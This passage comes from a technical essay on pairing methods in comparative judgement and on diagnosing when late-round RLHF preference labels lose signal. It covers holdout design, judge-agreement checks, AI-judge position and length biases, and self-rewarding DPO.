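| 12 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 20 | above 0.90 | 0.90 |

A school could match 15 adaptive rounds with about 18 random ones. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found larger savings, of about ten rounds, when judges separated the candidates very clearly. However, their figure for expert judges was a standard deviation of 6.6 logits, and adaptive pairing may have caused scores to spread that widely.

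### Correcting the scores afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn argue that the fault lies in how the software estimates scores, not in adaptive pairing, and that giving up adaptive pairing holds comparative judgement back. The software usually applies a correction to keep unbeaten essays on the scale, and this correction depends on the share of comparisons an essay has won. Adaptive pairing pushes every essay's share towards one half, even when the essay's score is extreme, so the correction weakens when it is most needed.

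They prefer a correction that adds a fraction of a win in each direction to every possible pair. With 150 essays and a total strength of 0.3, the fraction is 0.3/149, or about 0.002 of a win. These imaginary draws link the top of the scale to the bottom and partly make up for the real comparisons that the software avoided. The table gives the standard deviation, in logits, of Bramley and Vitello's essays under different corrections.

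| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Usual correction | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary draws, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary draws, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The imaginary draws remove most of the stretch, but a strength of 0.3 is too weak for the adaptive data and 0.5 seems too strong for the random data. An analyst therefore has to guess how much correction to apply to a session.

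Their other remedy avoids most of that guesswork. The analyst treats the estimated scores as if they were true, simulates the session 40 times with the same pairing rule, and refits the scores each time. If the refitted scores are, say, 20% more spread out on average than the scores used in the simulation, the original estimates are probably too spread out by a similar amount, and the analyst subtracts the difference. In simulations with 100 essays and 20 rounds, this removed nearly all the bias. However, the analyst needs to know the exact pairing rule, and Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply the method to the GCSE essays because the details of the pairing algorithm weren't available.

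### Comparing new essays with a fixed set

Computer-adaptive tests don't have this problem, because their designers measure the difficulty of each question beforehand. A student's lucky answer changes the estimate of that student's ability but not of the questions' difficulty. In ACJ, each candidate is also used to measure the others, so an error in one candidate's estimate can affect the rest.

Bramley and Vitello suggested giving ACJ a fixed scale, and Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer tried this in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*. Fifteen examiners first compared 160 economics essays in random pairs, with 30 judgements per essay. The researchers then took out 20 essays and fixed the scores of the other 140. Ten of the examiners placed the 20 essays back on the scale. They first compared each one with an essay from the middle of the fixed set.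 For each later comparison, the software chose the fixed essay whose score was closest to the latest score of the essay being placed.

With the full reference set and ten judgements per essay, the standard deviation of the 20 essays' scores was within 0.12 logits of its original value of 2.15. When the researchers fixed the reference scores after only eight judgements per essay, the new essays' scores were too spread out by about 0.9 to 1.1 logits, because the early reference scores were themselves too far apart.

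The test was easy because the same examiners had seen all the essays before. The reference set also took 2,400 judgements to build. That effort could make sense for an exam board that sets similar questions each year, because it can reuse the set. For a developer, the closest equivalent is a set of anchor responses to fixed prompts, but each new prompt would need its own set.

### Bayesian and entropy-based selection

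ACJ looks for pairs with similar provisional scores and pays no attention to how certain those scores are. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution for each candidate's quality and narrow it as results come in. The software can then choose the pair whose result should reduce its uncertainty the most. Statisticians usually measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is larger when a distribution is more spread out. If v is the variance of the current estimate of a gap and p is the predicted chance of winning, the expected reduction in entropy from one judgement is roughly

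$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + v\,p(1-p)\right)$$

Suppose two pairs both look like exact ties, but the estimated gap has a variance of 1 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Another judgement reduces entropy by 0.11 for the first pair and by 0.012 for the second. The software therefore stops choosing a near-tie once it has measured the gap well, whereas a rule based only on provisional scores may keep choosing it.

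Kinnear and colleagues list a Bayesian method by Gray and colleagues (2024) among the newer alternatives for CJ. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* tests Bayesian CJ, including a version with a separate model for each learning outcome, on real marking from a British university course. The separate models can show that assessors agree about, say, the use of evidence but not about structure, which a single scale would not show.

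Whether a Bayesian scale stretches depends on its prior, the spread of quality the software assumes before any results come in. Hamilton and Tawn show that the pairing rule has no effect on the likelihood, so a Bayesian analysis with the right prior stays accurate on average even when pairing is adaptive.

A prior that is too wide brings the problem back. After twelve close comparisons, a prior with a standard deviation of 2 logits keeps about 92% of the apparent difference, including any part due to luck. A prior that matches a spread of 0.1 keeps only 23%. Late in training, a developer doesn't know the spread, and a prior that was right for last month's responses may be much too wide for this month's.

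### The claim that ten comparisons are enough

RM now encourages users of its ACJ software, RM Compare, to plan shorter sessions. In *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, the company says that a 2025 meta-analysis by Kinnear and colleagues found reliable scales with "as few as 10 comparisons per item", instead of the earlier 26 to 37. The meta-analysis doesn't support that advice.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten decisions for every item. Each decision involves two items, so each item appears 20 times. The earlier figure of 26 to 37 counted appearances and was for a reliability of 0.90, not an SSR of 0.80. Much of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the change of units and the lower target. With random pairs and a spread of 1.59, ten appearances per essay give a reliability of about 0.72, and 20 give about 0.84.

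The recommendation also comes only from non-adaptive sessions. Kinnear and colleagues left out the 19 adaptive ones because of the inflation. Those sessions had an average SSR of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of judgements. RM, however, applies the result to adaptive sessions.

RM suggests starting with about ten comparisons per item and adding more only if SSR is below 0.8. If SSR is too high in early rounds, users who follow this advice will stop too soon. Ten is also fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch set as the minimum for trusting SSR. An example session in RM Compare's *Adaptivity* reached a reliability of 0.86 after 12 rounds. Twelve rounds are enough only if the software kept opponents 2.5 logits apart.

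RM does cite some independent evidence for its software. In Wang and Zheng's work on spoken language tests, a high SSR occurred alongside high split-half reliability and close agreement with experts who used detailed criteria. This is a good reason to trust those sessions, but it doesn't show that ten comparisons are enough in other sessions.

A stopping rule based on standard errors may be safer, because stretching the scale raises SSR but doesn't shrink the standard error. RM Compare's *ACJ in Action* (2025) discusses a study by Gürel and colleagues that applied such a rule to writing. Even when the standard error is small, though, the essays may differ by less than that error.

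### What adaptive pairing can save

A comparison is most informative about the gap between two candidates when they are exactly tied, which limits what any pairing rule can achieve. The table compares random pairing with an ideal rule that pairs only exactly tied candidates, with 12 judgements per candidate.

| Spread | Reliability, random pairs | Reliability, ideal pairs | Judgements saved at best |
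|---|---|---|---|
| 3.61 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 1.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 4% |

The ideal rule saves half the judgements, as Pollitt hoped, at a variance of 3.61 (a standard deviation of 1.9 logits). It saves almost none at a variance of 0.1, because random pairs are already near-ties and choosing among them can't make the candidates easier to separate.

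RM's repair also fails here. When the spread is 0.1, fewer than one pair in a thousand has a true gap of 1.5 logits or more. Software that requires this gap will mostly select pairs whose provisional scores are wrong. When responses have become nearly equal, a developer who wants to measure how far apart they are should therefore pair them at random.

### When a reward model chooses the pairs

A developer may still want to choose pairs for other reasons, such as teaching a reward model about unfamiliar prompts. Typically, the developer trains a reward model on earlier labels, uses it to score a large pool of new response pairs, and sends judges only the pairs with close scores. This resembles ACJ, but the ACJ experiments all used essays or portfolios that appeared many times, so their results may not apply here.

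Essay A kept its high score because its early wins determined its later opponents. A response that appears in only one comparison has no later opponents, so a lucky win can't affect it in this way. But the same loop occurs if a developer ranks 16 responses to one prompt by a knockout tournament. Even if all 16 are equally good, one must finish with four wins in a row. The loop can also occur when a developer ranks versions of a model and keeps matching those with similar scores.

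In the one-comparison case, the reward model is what carries over from one round to the next. Its mistakes affect which pairs judges see, but choosing close pairs can expose some of those mistakes. Suppose the model has learned by chance to give longer responses an extra 0.3 logits. When it predicts a tie between a long response and a short one, the short one is really 0.3 logits better and should win 57% of the time. Training on the judges' labels reduces the mistaken preference for length.

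If judges share the preference for length, they will also see a tie. Their votes will split evenly, and the reward model will appear right, just as coin tosses seemed to confirm essay A's score. Random pairing wouldn't solve this problem either, since the same judges would still favour length.

Mistakes that the reward model makes with confidence are harder to catch. Suppose it scores confident medical answers 2 logits above cautious ones, when the cautious ones are better. It then predicts that the confident answer will win 88% of the time. If the developer sends judges only pairs with predictions between 40% and 60%, the judges will rarely see a confident medical answer beside a cautious one, and the mistake can persist however many labels they add. In this respect the loop is worse than ACJ, where judges at least continue to see every essay.

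Choosing close pairs also distorts what the developer can learn about the data, but in the opposite direction from ACJ. With a spread of 1.59, two judges agree on about 68% of random pairs. On pairs that a good reward model picked as close, they agree little more than half the time. As the reward model gets better at finding close pairs, agreement falls from week to week, even if the policy's responses remain just as varied. A developer who watches only these labels could easily mistake this effect of selection for information collapse.

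### Keeping a randomly paired holdout

The remedy is to set aside some pairs chosen without the reward model. For each batch, the developer draws prompts at random and samples two responses to each from the current policy. The same judges label these pairs, which are mixed in with the others so that the judges can't tell them apart. The developer doesn't use these labels for training or for choosing later pairs.

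Judge agreement and tie rates in this holdout describe the whole batch, so the developer can compare them from week to week. The developer can also use the holdout to check whether the reward model is overconfident. For example, they can take the pairs where the model gave one candidate an 80% to 90% chance of winning and count how often judges preferred that candidate. If judges preferred it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident on those pairs, and sorting them by topic may show where.

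The holdout has to grow as the responses become more alike. At a spread of 0.1, the better response wins about 59% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 59% of single labels. By the 2.63/margin² rule, showing that such a model does better than chance takes about 330 labels at this spread and about 1,300 at a spread of 0.025. Estimating agreement between judges requires repeated labels on the same pairs, about 1,800 in the earlier example.

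If a developer buys 10,000 labels a week and reserves 1,000 for the holdout, training on the other 9,000 increases the standard errors of the reward model's estimates by about 5%, assuming all labels are equally informative. This increase is small, and the developer can partly reverse it by moving old holdout labels into the training data once a newer holdout has replaced them. Those labels will be less useful by then because the policy will have changed.

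If the developer pairs everything at random, any random part of the batch can serve as the holdout, provided the developer keeps it out of training until the checks are finished. An exam board that prefers adaptive pairing can run an extra session, as Bramley and Vitello did. Theirs used 20 essays and took 170 judgements, on top of about 1,080 in the adaptive session, and it was enough to show that the reliability of 0.97 was wrong.

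## Detecting that late preference data has lost its signal

Meta's data from 2023 are still the clearest public record of near-ties building up during training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". To make the responses differ, Meta drew them from different versions of the model and varied how random the sampling was. Even so, the share of negligible or unsure ratings rose "dramatically" over the batches, while the share of strong preferences fell. Meta plotted this change without giving percentages.

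The share rose even though the prompts were getting harder. Meta had asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and work up to complex ones, and the lower rewards for responses to later prompts suggest that the annotators did.

Touvron and colleagues attribute the unsure ratings to better models, which often produced two equally good answers. Annotators may also have missed real differences between long answers to complex prompts. In the batch statistics, the average response grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008. Meta also kept adding new annotators, who may have used the ratings differently.

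Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch to test its reward models. It also tried to make use of the strength ratings by adding a required lead, m, to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. In the larger version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. The smaller version used a third of these values. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the response that the annotator chose.

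| Required lead | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The required lead helped a little on clear pairs and made almost no difference on the closest ones. It also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which can disrupt the reinforcement learning that follows.

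An accuracy of 54.5% is above chance, so even the unsure labels contained some signal, though part of it could have been a shared bias. The reward models were still improving with each batch when collection ended, and more than half of the comparisons came from the last four batches. A rising share of near-ties therefore doesn't show that new labels have become useless.

### What developers have disclosed since

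Developers have published little about their late rounds since then. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for its next generation of models, Meta dropped the required lead because it helped less as the data grew, and removed pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found it unclear whether Llama 3's other cleaning steps applied to preference data. For Llama 4, it found only a vague mention of classifiers that select high-quality prompts and responses.

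Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also describes teams new to RLHF that still don't trust their model in the last weeks of a contract but have to keep buying labels on its responses. Late labels can therefore be poor for reasons unrelated to near-ties.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reviews OpenAI's older work on summarisation. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs when one summary came from an early model and the other from a human writer, and on about 65% when both came from the same trained policy. Agreement of 65% still corresponds to a typical margin of 0.27, so two samples from one policy aren't necessarily nearly tied.

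### Six checks for each round

A developer can run the following checks each round on the randomly paired holdout, so that the choice of pairs doesn't affect the results.

The share of ties or unsure ratings is the first thing to check because measuring it takes no extra work. Responses closer in quality raise this share, but only up to a limit. In the Rao–Kupper model with κ = 1.5, ties make up about 15% of answers at a spread of 0.75 and 19% at a spread of 0.1, and they can never exceed 20%. A rise from 15% to 30% therefore has another cause. Judges may have become more willing to call ties, or the policy may be producing near-copies. Near-copies can push the share above 20% because the model assumes that judges are equally error-prone on every pair, but they make almost no errors about two texts that differ by one word.

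Software can look for near-copies by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give increasingly uniform answers, and it treats a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 even when the two responses to a prompt expressed different ideas, so a developer should read a sample of the flagged pairs before treating them as copies.

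The next check is whether judges agree on repeated pairs, using the relabelling and shuffling procedure described earlier. Two judges agree with probability ½ + 2 × margin², so agreement gets close to 50% well before the signal is gone. At 52% agreement, the typical margin is still 0.10. If agreement is no higher than in the shuffled data, the judges have no detectable shared preference.

The developer can then group the repeated pairs by the reward model's predicted gap and calculate agreement within each group. Suppose overall agreement has fallen, but judges still agree on 61% of pairs with a predicted gap of about 1 logit, as they did in earlier rounds. Then the judges are behaving as before, and agreement fell because there are more close pairs. If agreement has fallen at every predicted gap, either the judges have changed or the reward model no longer predicts gaps well for the new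 responses.

A developer can distinguish between these two explanations using anchor pairs, whose gaps are already known from many earlier judgements. The developer mixes these with new pairs so that judges don't recognise the anchors. On a pair 1.1 logits apart, judges should pick the better response 75% of the time. If they pick it only 65% of the time, the judges have changed, because the anchor pairs are the same. Detecting a drop of that size with 90% power takes about 440 anchor judgements per round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter drift in annotators' labels. The anchors should appear throughout a session because a judge's state can also change during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing for this problem.

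Good results on clear anchors don't guarantee good labels on close pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases still give inconsistent answers elsewhere. Some anchor pairs should therefore be as long and as closely matched as the current response pairs.

The next check is the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs, which is easy to misread because noisy labels limit even a perfect model to ½ plus the average margin. If V is the average squared margin from the repeated pairs, the average margin can't exceed √V, so accuracy can't exceed ½ + √V. At 52% agreement, V is 0.01 and the limit is 60%. An accuracy of 58% would then be excellent, while 51% would mean that the judges still share preferences that the reward model has missed, perhaps because it has seen too few responses from the latest policy.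 The developer can test that explanation by retraining with the newest batch and checking whether accuracy on the holdout improves.

For the same reason, accuracies on different datasets aren't comparable. Meta's final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs but 80.0% on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset.

The last check is how often judges choose the longer response or the one shown first. If they consistently favor longer text by 0.3 logits, and length is unrelated to quality, the longer response wins about 55% of the time at a spread of 1.59 and 57% at 0.1. The rate barely changes even when length decides many more comparisons, so the developer should also recalculate agreement on pairs of equal length. Human judges seem less affected by the order of responses. In No More Marking's database of 37 million human decisions, judges chose the script on the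 left 51% of the time.

### Why the votes split evenly

In an example from Gooding and Mansoor, 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip. In both summaries, the poster asks whether to revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new, but in one the poster also asks for the best route. The votes don't show whether the annotators saw no difference, or whether half firmly wanted the route included and half didn't.

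Showing the same judges the pair again a few weeks later, as suggested earlier, can settle this. Let m be the panel's average margin on a pair, and s² the variance of the individual judges' margins. Then

$$\text{agreement between judges} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2m^2$$

$$\text{agreement of a judge with themselves} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2(m^2 + s^2)$$

Suppose half the panel picks response A 90% of the time and the other half picks B 90% of the time. The average margin is zero, so two judges drawn at random agree half the time. But each judge's own margin is 0.4 toward A or B, so they repeat their own choice 82% of the time. If every judge were indifferent, both rates of agreement would be 50%.

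When a pair is shown a second time, the two essays should switch sides. A judge who always clicks on the left will then contradict every earlier choice instead of appearing consistent.

Careless judges also contradict themselves, but they do so on clear pairs as well as close ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users with different levels of attention, estimated each user's attentiveness, and removed the inattentive users' labels before training with DPO. Filtering raised the average reward by over 10% and the win rate against the original model by about 5%, despite leaving less data. However, the responses came from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so many pairs probably differed widely in quality. Attentiveness would be harder to estimate from near-ties.

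If the judges pass clear anchors but contradict themselves on new pairs, the difference may be too subtle for them to judge. The developer can give a sample of these pairs to experts with more time or better tools, such as a program that runs the code in the responses. In the summarisation work, agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the pairs. Some of that increase could have come from researchers persuading each other rather than seeing the difference more clearly, so it's safer to have experts decide independently.

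| Why votes split evenly | Same judge, shown the pair again | Clear anchors | Independent experts with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges are indifferent | Repeats about half of choices | Correct | Also split |
| Judges are firmly divided | Repeats most choices | Correct | Often divided too |
| Judges are careless | Repeats about half of choices | Often wrong | May agree |
| Difference is beyond their competence | Repeats about half of choices | Correct | Agree |

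These patterns can mix. For instance, judges who can't follow a proof may all choose the longer one. They will then be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong, which only the experts' judgments would reveal.

### Judge misfit

CJ software has its own statistic for finding unusual judges, called infit. For each judge, it compares how surprising their decisions were with how surprising the fitted scale predicts they should be:

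$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (y - p)^2}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

Here p is the predicted chance that the first candidate wins, y is 1 if the judge chose it and 0 if not, and the sums cover all the judge's decisions. A typical judge scores about 1. No More Marking tells users that values above 1.2 indicate less consistent judging.

Infit works well when candidates differ widely. If one essay has a 90% chance of winning, a judge who picks it adds 0.01 to infit's numerator, and one who picks the other adds 0.81. But at an exact tie, either choice adds 0.25, which is also the expected value under the model. A careless judge who sees only exact ties would therefore get a perfect infit of 1.

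A judge who tosses a coin for every decision has an expected infit of (½ − w)/w, where w is the average of p(1−p). This is 2.1 at a spread of 1.59 and about 1.5 at a spread of 0.5, so a threshold of 1.2 is enough to identify this judge easily, but it is only 1.09 at a spread of 0.1. A lower threshold might help, but infit also requires accurate quality scores, which are hard to obtain when candidates are so close.

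Infit can also miss a divided panel. If half the judges value clarity and half value accuracy, the software may put a clear response and an accurate one at the same point on the scale, so neither group looks unusual. When only one judge has different values, that judge gets a high infit, even if they are careful. Researchers can use repeat judgements to distinguish such a judge from a careless one.

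In preference datasets, where most responses appear only once, the developer can calculate infit from the anchor pairs, whose gaps are known. The developer could also use the reward model's predictions for p, but this would penalise judges for disagreeing with the reward model's mistakes.

### AI judges on close pairs

AI judges could make these checks much cheaper, but their overall agreement with people is weak evidence of how they handle close pairs. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 teachers' decisions on secondary school writing. *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports 77% agreement in the company's first national history assessment, compared with a typical 85% for writing.

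No More Marking explains that these figures measure how often teachers chose the piece with the higher score, where the scores combine all the decisions, most of them by AI. They don't measure how often two judges agreed on the same pair. A score based on about 20 decisions is more dependable than one AI judgement, so teachers would probably agree less often with individual AI judgements. The teacher's decision also contributes to the scores, which slightly inflates agreement on close pairs.

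The company does publish some information about close pairs. Of the 22,913 disagreements, half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and 90% involved pieces no more than 45 points apart. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* gives the standard deviation of scores as about 40 points. If the scores follow a bell curve and the software paired pieces at random, we can estimate how often teachers and AI agreed at each distance:

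| Difference in score | Estimated share of decisions | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 21% | 59% |
| 15 to 45 points | 36% | 81% |
| More than 45 points | 43% | 96% |

The 59% depends on the standard deviation, and would fall to 53% if that were 46 points, as it was for a group of younger pupils whose work only humans judged.

The AI may still be as good as teachers on close pairs. If 40 points correspond to 2.5 logits, the usual standard deviation for CJ, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that human judges would choose the better of two pieces within 15 points only about 61% of the time. Agreement on history may also be lower because the essays are closer in quality. If their standard deviation were about 1.4 logits instead of 2.4, agreement would fall from 85% to 77% even if the AI judged just as well. Average agreement would also fall if the AI were worse at judging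 history, so the average alone can't show which explanation is right.

An average can also hide a bias. Suppose an AI judge follows quality perfectly except for a 0.3-logit preference for longer text. When essay quality has a standard deviation of 2.5 logits, this preference reverses about 3% of the judge's choices, nearly all on close pairs, and lowers its agreement with unbiased teachers by about a quarter of a percentage point. When the standard deviation is 0.1 logits, the preference reverses a quarter of the judge's choices.

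No More Marking has checked the largest disagreements between the AI and human judges by hand. In *So, can AI assess writing?*, it attributes the ten largest in its first trial to human error, such as clicking the wrong button or being put off by handwriting. This is good evidence that the AI rarely makes large errors, but large errors aren't the main concern when responses are nearly tied.

Repeating the AI's judgements doesn't resolve close pairs either. In No More Marking's *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature*, scores from separate runs had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. The company found this reassuring, and thought much higher values could mean the model was consistently wrong. On a scale with a standard deviation of 40 points, a correlation of 0.93 implies an error of about 15 points in the difference between two essays, so essays closer than that will often swap order between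 runs. According to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), cheaper models now let the company judge each piece many times, which helps remove "inconsistent and biased judgements". Repetition averages out inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a bias that recurs in every run.

AI judges may also be more sensitive to order than people. No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, make 398 comparisons of children's stories in both orders, and 23% of its decisions changed. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and Vosoughi, 2024) found that this position bias depends strongly on how far apart the answers are in quality. In April 2026, Lech Mazur launched a test using two lightly edited versions of the same story, which are about as close as candidates can get. The median model reversed 45% of its decisive choices when the order changed, and GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. A judge who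 tossed a coin would reverse 50%, and one who always picked the same position would reverse 100%. Developers should therefore show an AI judge each close pair in both orders and record a tie if its answers conflict.

*Artificial Hivemind* had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses to 50 open-ended prompts. Scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less well with the human ratings when people rated the two responses as similar or disagreed about which was better. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the paper's evidence that models give uniform answers, but didn't re-examine these correlations.

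A correlation falls whenever the candidates vary less, so the drop in correlation doesn't show that AI judges become less accurate on similar responses. If an AI judge's errors vary as much as true quality, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. *Artificial Hivemind* also argues that reward models give quite different scores to responses that people rate equally. A better test of that claim would be to check whether the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of winning in pairs on which people split evenly.

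AI judges can rank work wrongly even when the spread of their scores is right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five recent models mark physics work one piece at a time. On structured questions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ranked the answers much as human markers did. On 55 scripts of physics essays, showing the models marked examples brought their average mark close to the human one, but their rankings remained almost unrelated to the human ranking. Yeadon and colleagues caution that unreliable human marks also limit what this comparison can establish. A developer who wants to replace human judges on close pairs should first test the AI on close anchors whose order experts have confirmed.

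### Comparing two rounds

Suppose a developer compares round 3 of a collection with round 10. Judges have to choose a response unless the two are practically the same, and then say whether they are confident. In each round, ten judges label 500 random pairs. These are invented results:

| Check | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "practically the same" | 1% | 9% |
| Marked "not confident" | 15% | 19% |
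| Agreement between judges | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreement at a predicted gap of about 1 logit | 61% | 60% |
| Accuracy on anchors 1.1 logits apart | 75% | 74% |
| Reward-model accuracy on fresh pairs | 67% | 57% |
| Highest possible accuracy, ½ + √V | 75% | 61% |
| Longer response wins | 56% | 57% |
| First-shown response wins | 51% | 51% |
| Agreement between judges, equal-length pairs | 62.0% | 51.2% |
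| Same judge repeats a choice after three weeks | 63% | 53% |
| Agreement between experts with more time | 63% | 52% |

The judges are as accurate on the anchors as before, and they agree as often as before at a given predicted gap, so they haven't become careless. Individual judges repeat their own choices only slightly more often than they agree with each other, which rules out a firmly divided panel. The experts do no better, so extra skill or time probably wouldn't help. The reward model's accuracy has fallen by ten points, but it is still close to the limit the labels allow. The best explanation is that the policy's responses have become nearly equal in quality, and some are near-copies.

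Different results in round 10 would have supported different conclusions. If judges had repeated 80% of their choices, the developer would have had to decide whose preferences to follow. If experts had agreed on 75% of pairs, that would have meant the responses still differed in ways that better judges could label. Accuracy of 64% on the anchors would have suggested retraining or replacing judges.

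The labels in round 10 still contain some signal. With 500 pairs and ten judges, agreement of 52.3% is about seven standard errors above chance. But on pairs of equal length, agreement is only 1.2 points above chance, compared with 2.3 for all pairs, so length may account for about half of what the judges still agree on, up from about 4% in round 3. The estimate for round 10 is rough, because only about 150 pairs had responses of equal length. The judges' preference for longer text hasn't changed, but a reward model trained on round 10 alone would learn about as much from that preference as from everything else the judges agree on.

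## Restoring differences between candidates

When the policy's responses have become nearly equal, as in round 10 of that example, a developer can get responses from other sources, write prompts that are harder to answer well, change how people judge, or stop buying labels.

### How training makes responses alike

In the ideal case, RLHF makes a response's new probability proportional to its old one times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the original model. Suppose a model answers a prompt in three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 0.5, training changes the probabilities to 4%, 16% and 80%. Two samples now take the same approach 67% of the time, up from 38%, and the variance of the reward falls from 0.61 to 0.25.

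Sampling at a higher temperature, which raises the chance of picking unlikely words, restores some variety. But much of that variety consists of worse answers that training had suppressed and mistakes the policy rarely makes in normal use.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them itself. It then trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one, and repeats the process with new prompts. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked this process in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Over four rounds, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two also became more similar.

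Their remedy takes the two responses from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model both write seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and the current model scores them all. The chosen response is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of all 14, from either model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary successor, which writes seven more responses to each prompt. The successor's best response replaces the chosen one if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

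On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for a preference for longer answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| With the initial model's responses | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
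| With the successor's responses too | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial model's responses. The successor added only 0.4 points to the win rate, well within sampling error on 805 questions, though it took half as many rounds. Each of those rounds has two DPO runs, so the total number of runs is the same. The full method still generates and scores more responses, about 210,000 compared with 140,000 if ordinary self-rewarding also samples seven per prompt.

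The benefit varied between models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.53% to 34.01%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ordinary win rate rose by less than a point. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ordinary win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%, but the length-controlled rate hardly changed, so most of that gain probably came from longer answers.

### The vanishing-gradient argument

Wang and colleagues explain the problem with the gradient that DPO uses to update the policy:

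$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected response, and r̂ is the gap between them that DPO computes from the policy. The researchers prove that the term in square brackets is at most C times the distance between the two responses' internal representations. They conclude that the gradient vanishes as the representations converge.

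The proof's weak point is C, the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the line between the two representations. C is finite for any one pair, but the proof sets no limit that holds for all pairs. If the distance between the representations fell to a tenth and C rose tenfold, the bound would stay the same. A common limit would exist for a single fixed model with bounded representations, but the model changes every round. The proof also treats text as continuous, although text is discrete.

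The conclusion still holds for near-copies. Two identical responses push the policy in exactly opposite directions, so their effects cancel. But two different answers of equal quality have different representations, and their gradient can stay large. The problem with such a pair is its nearly random label, which may make the gradient point the wrong way.

A wide gap doesn't keep the gradient strong either, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does. The factor 1 − σ(r̂) starts at 0.5 in every DPO run and shrinks as the policy learns to tell the two responses apart. It is below 0.05 when r̂ reaches 3, so easy pairs soon contribute little to the gradient.

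### The model as its own judge

The gap may also have shrunk because the judge was getting worse. If quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of seven responses are 2.7 standard deviations apart on average. When a judge picks the responses it considers best and worst, the expected difference in their true quality is that figure times the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If that correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the gap would shrink ninefold even if the responses were as varied as before.

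The rise in similarity suggests that the responses converged, but a poor judge also picks less extreme responses, which tend to be more alike. Having an outside judge score all seven responses in every round would show whether their variance fell.

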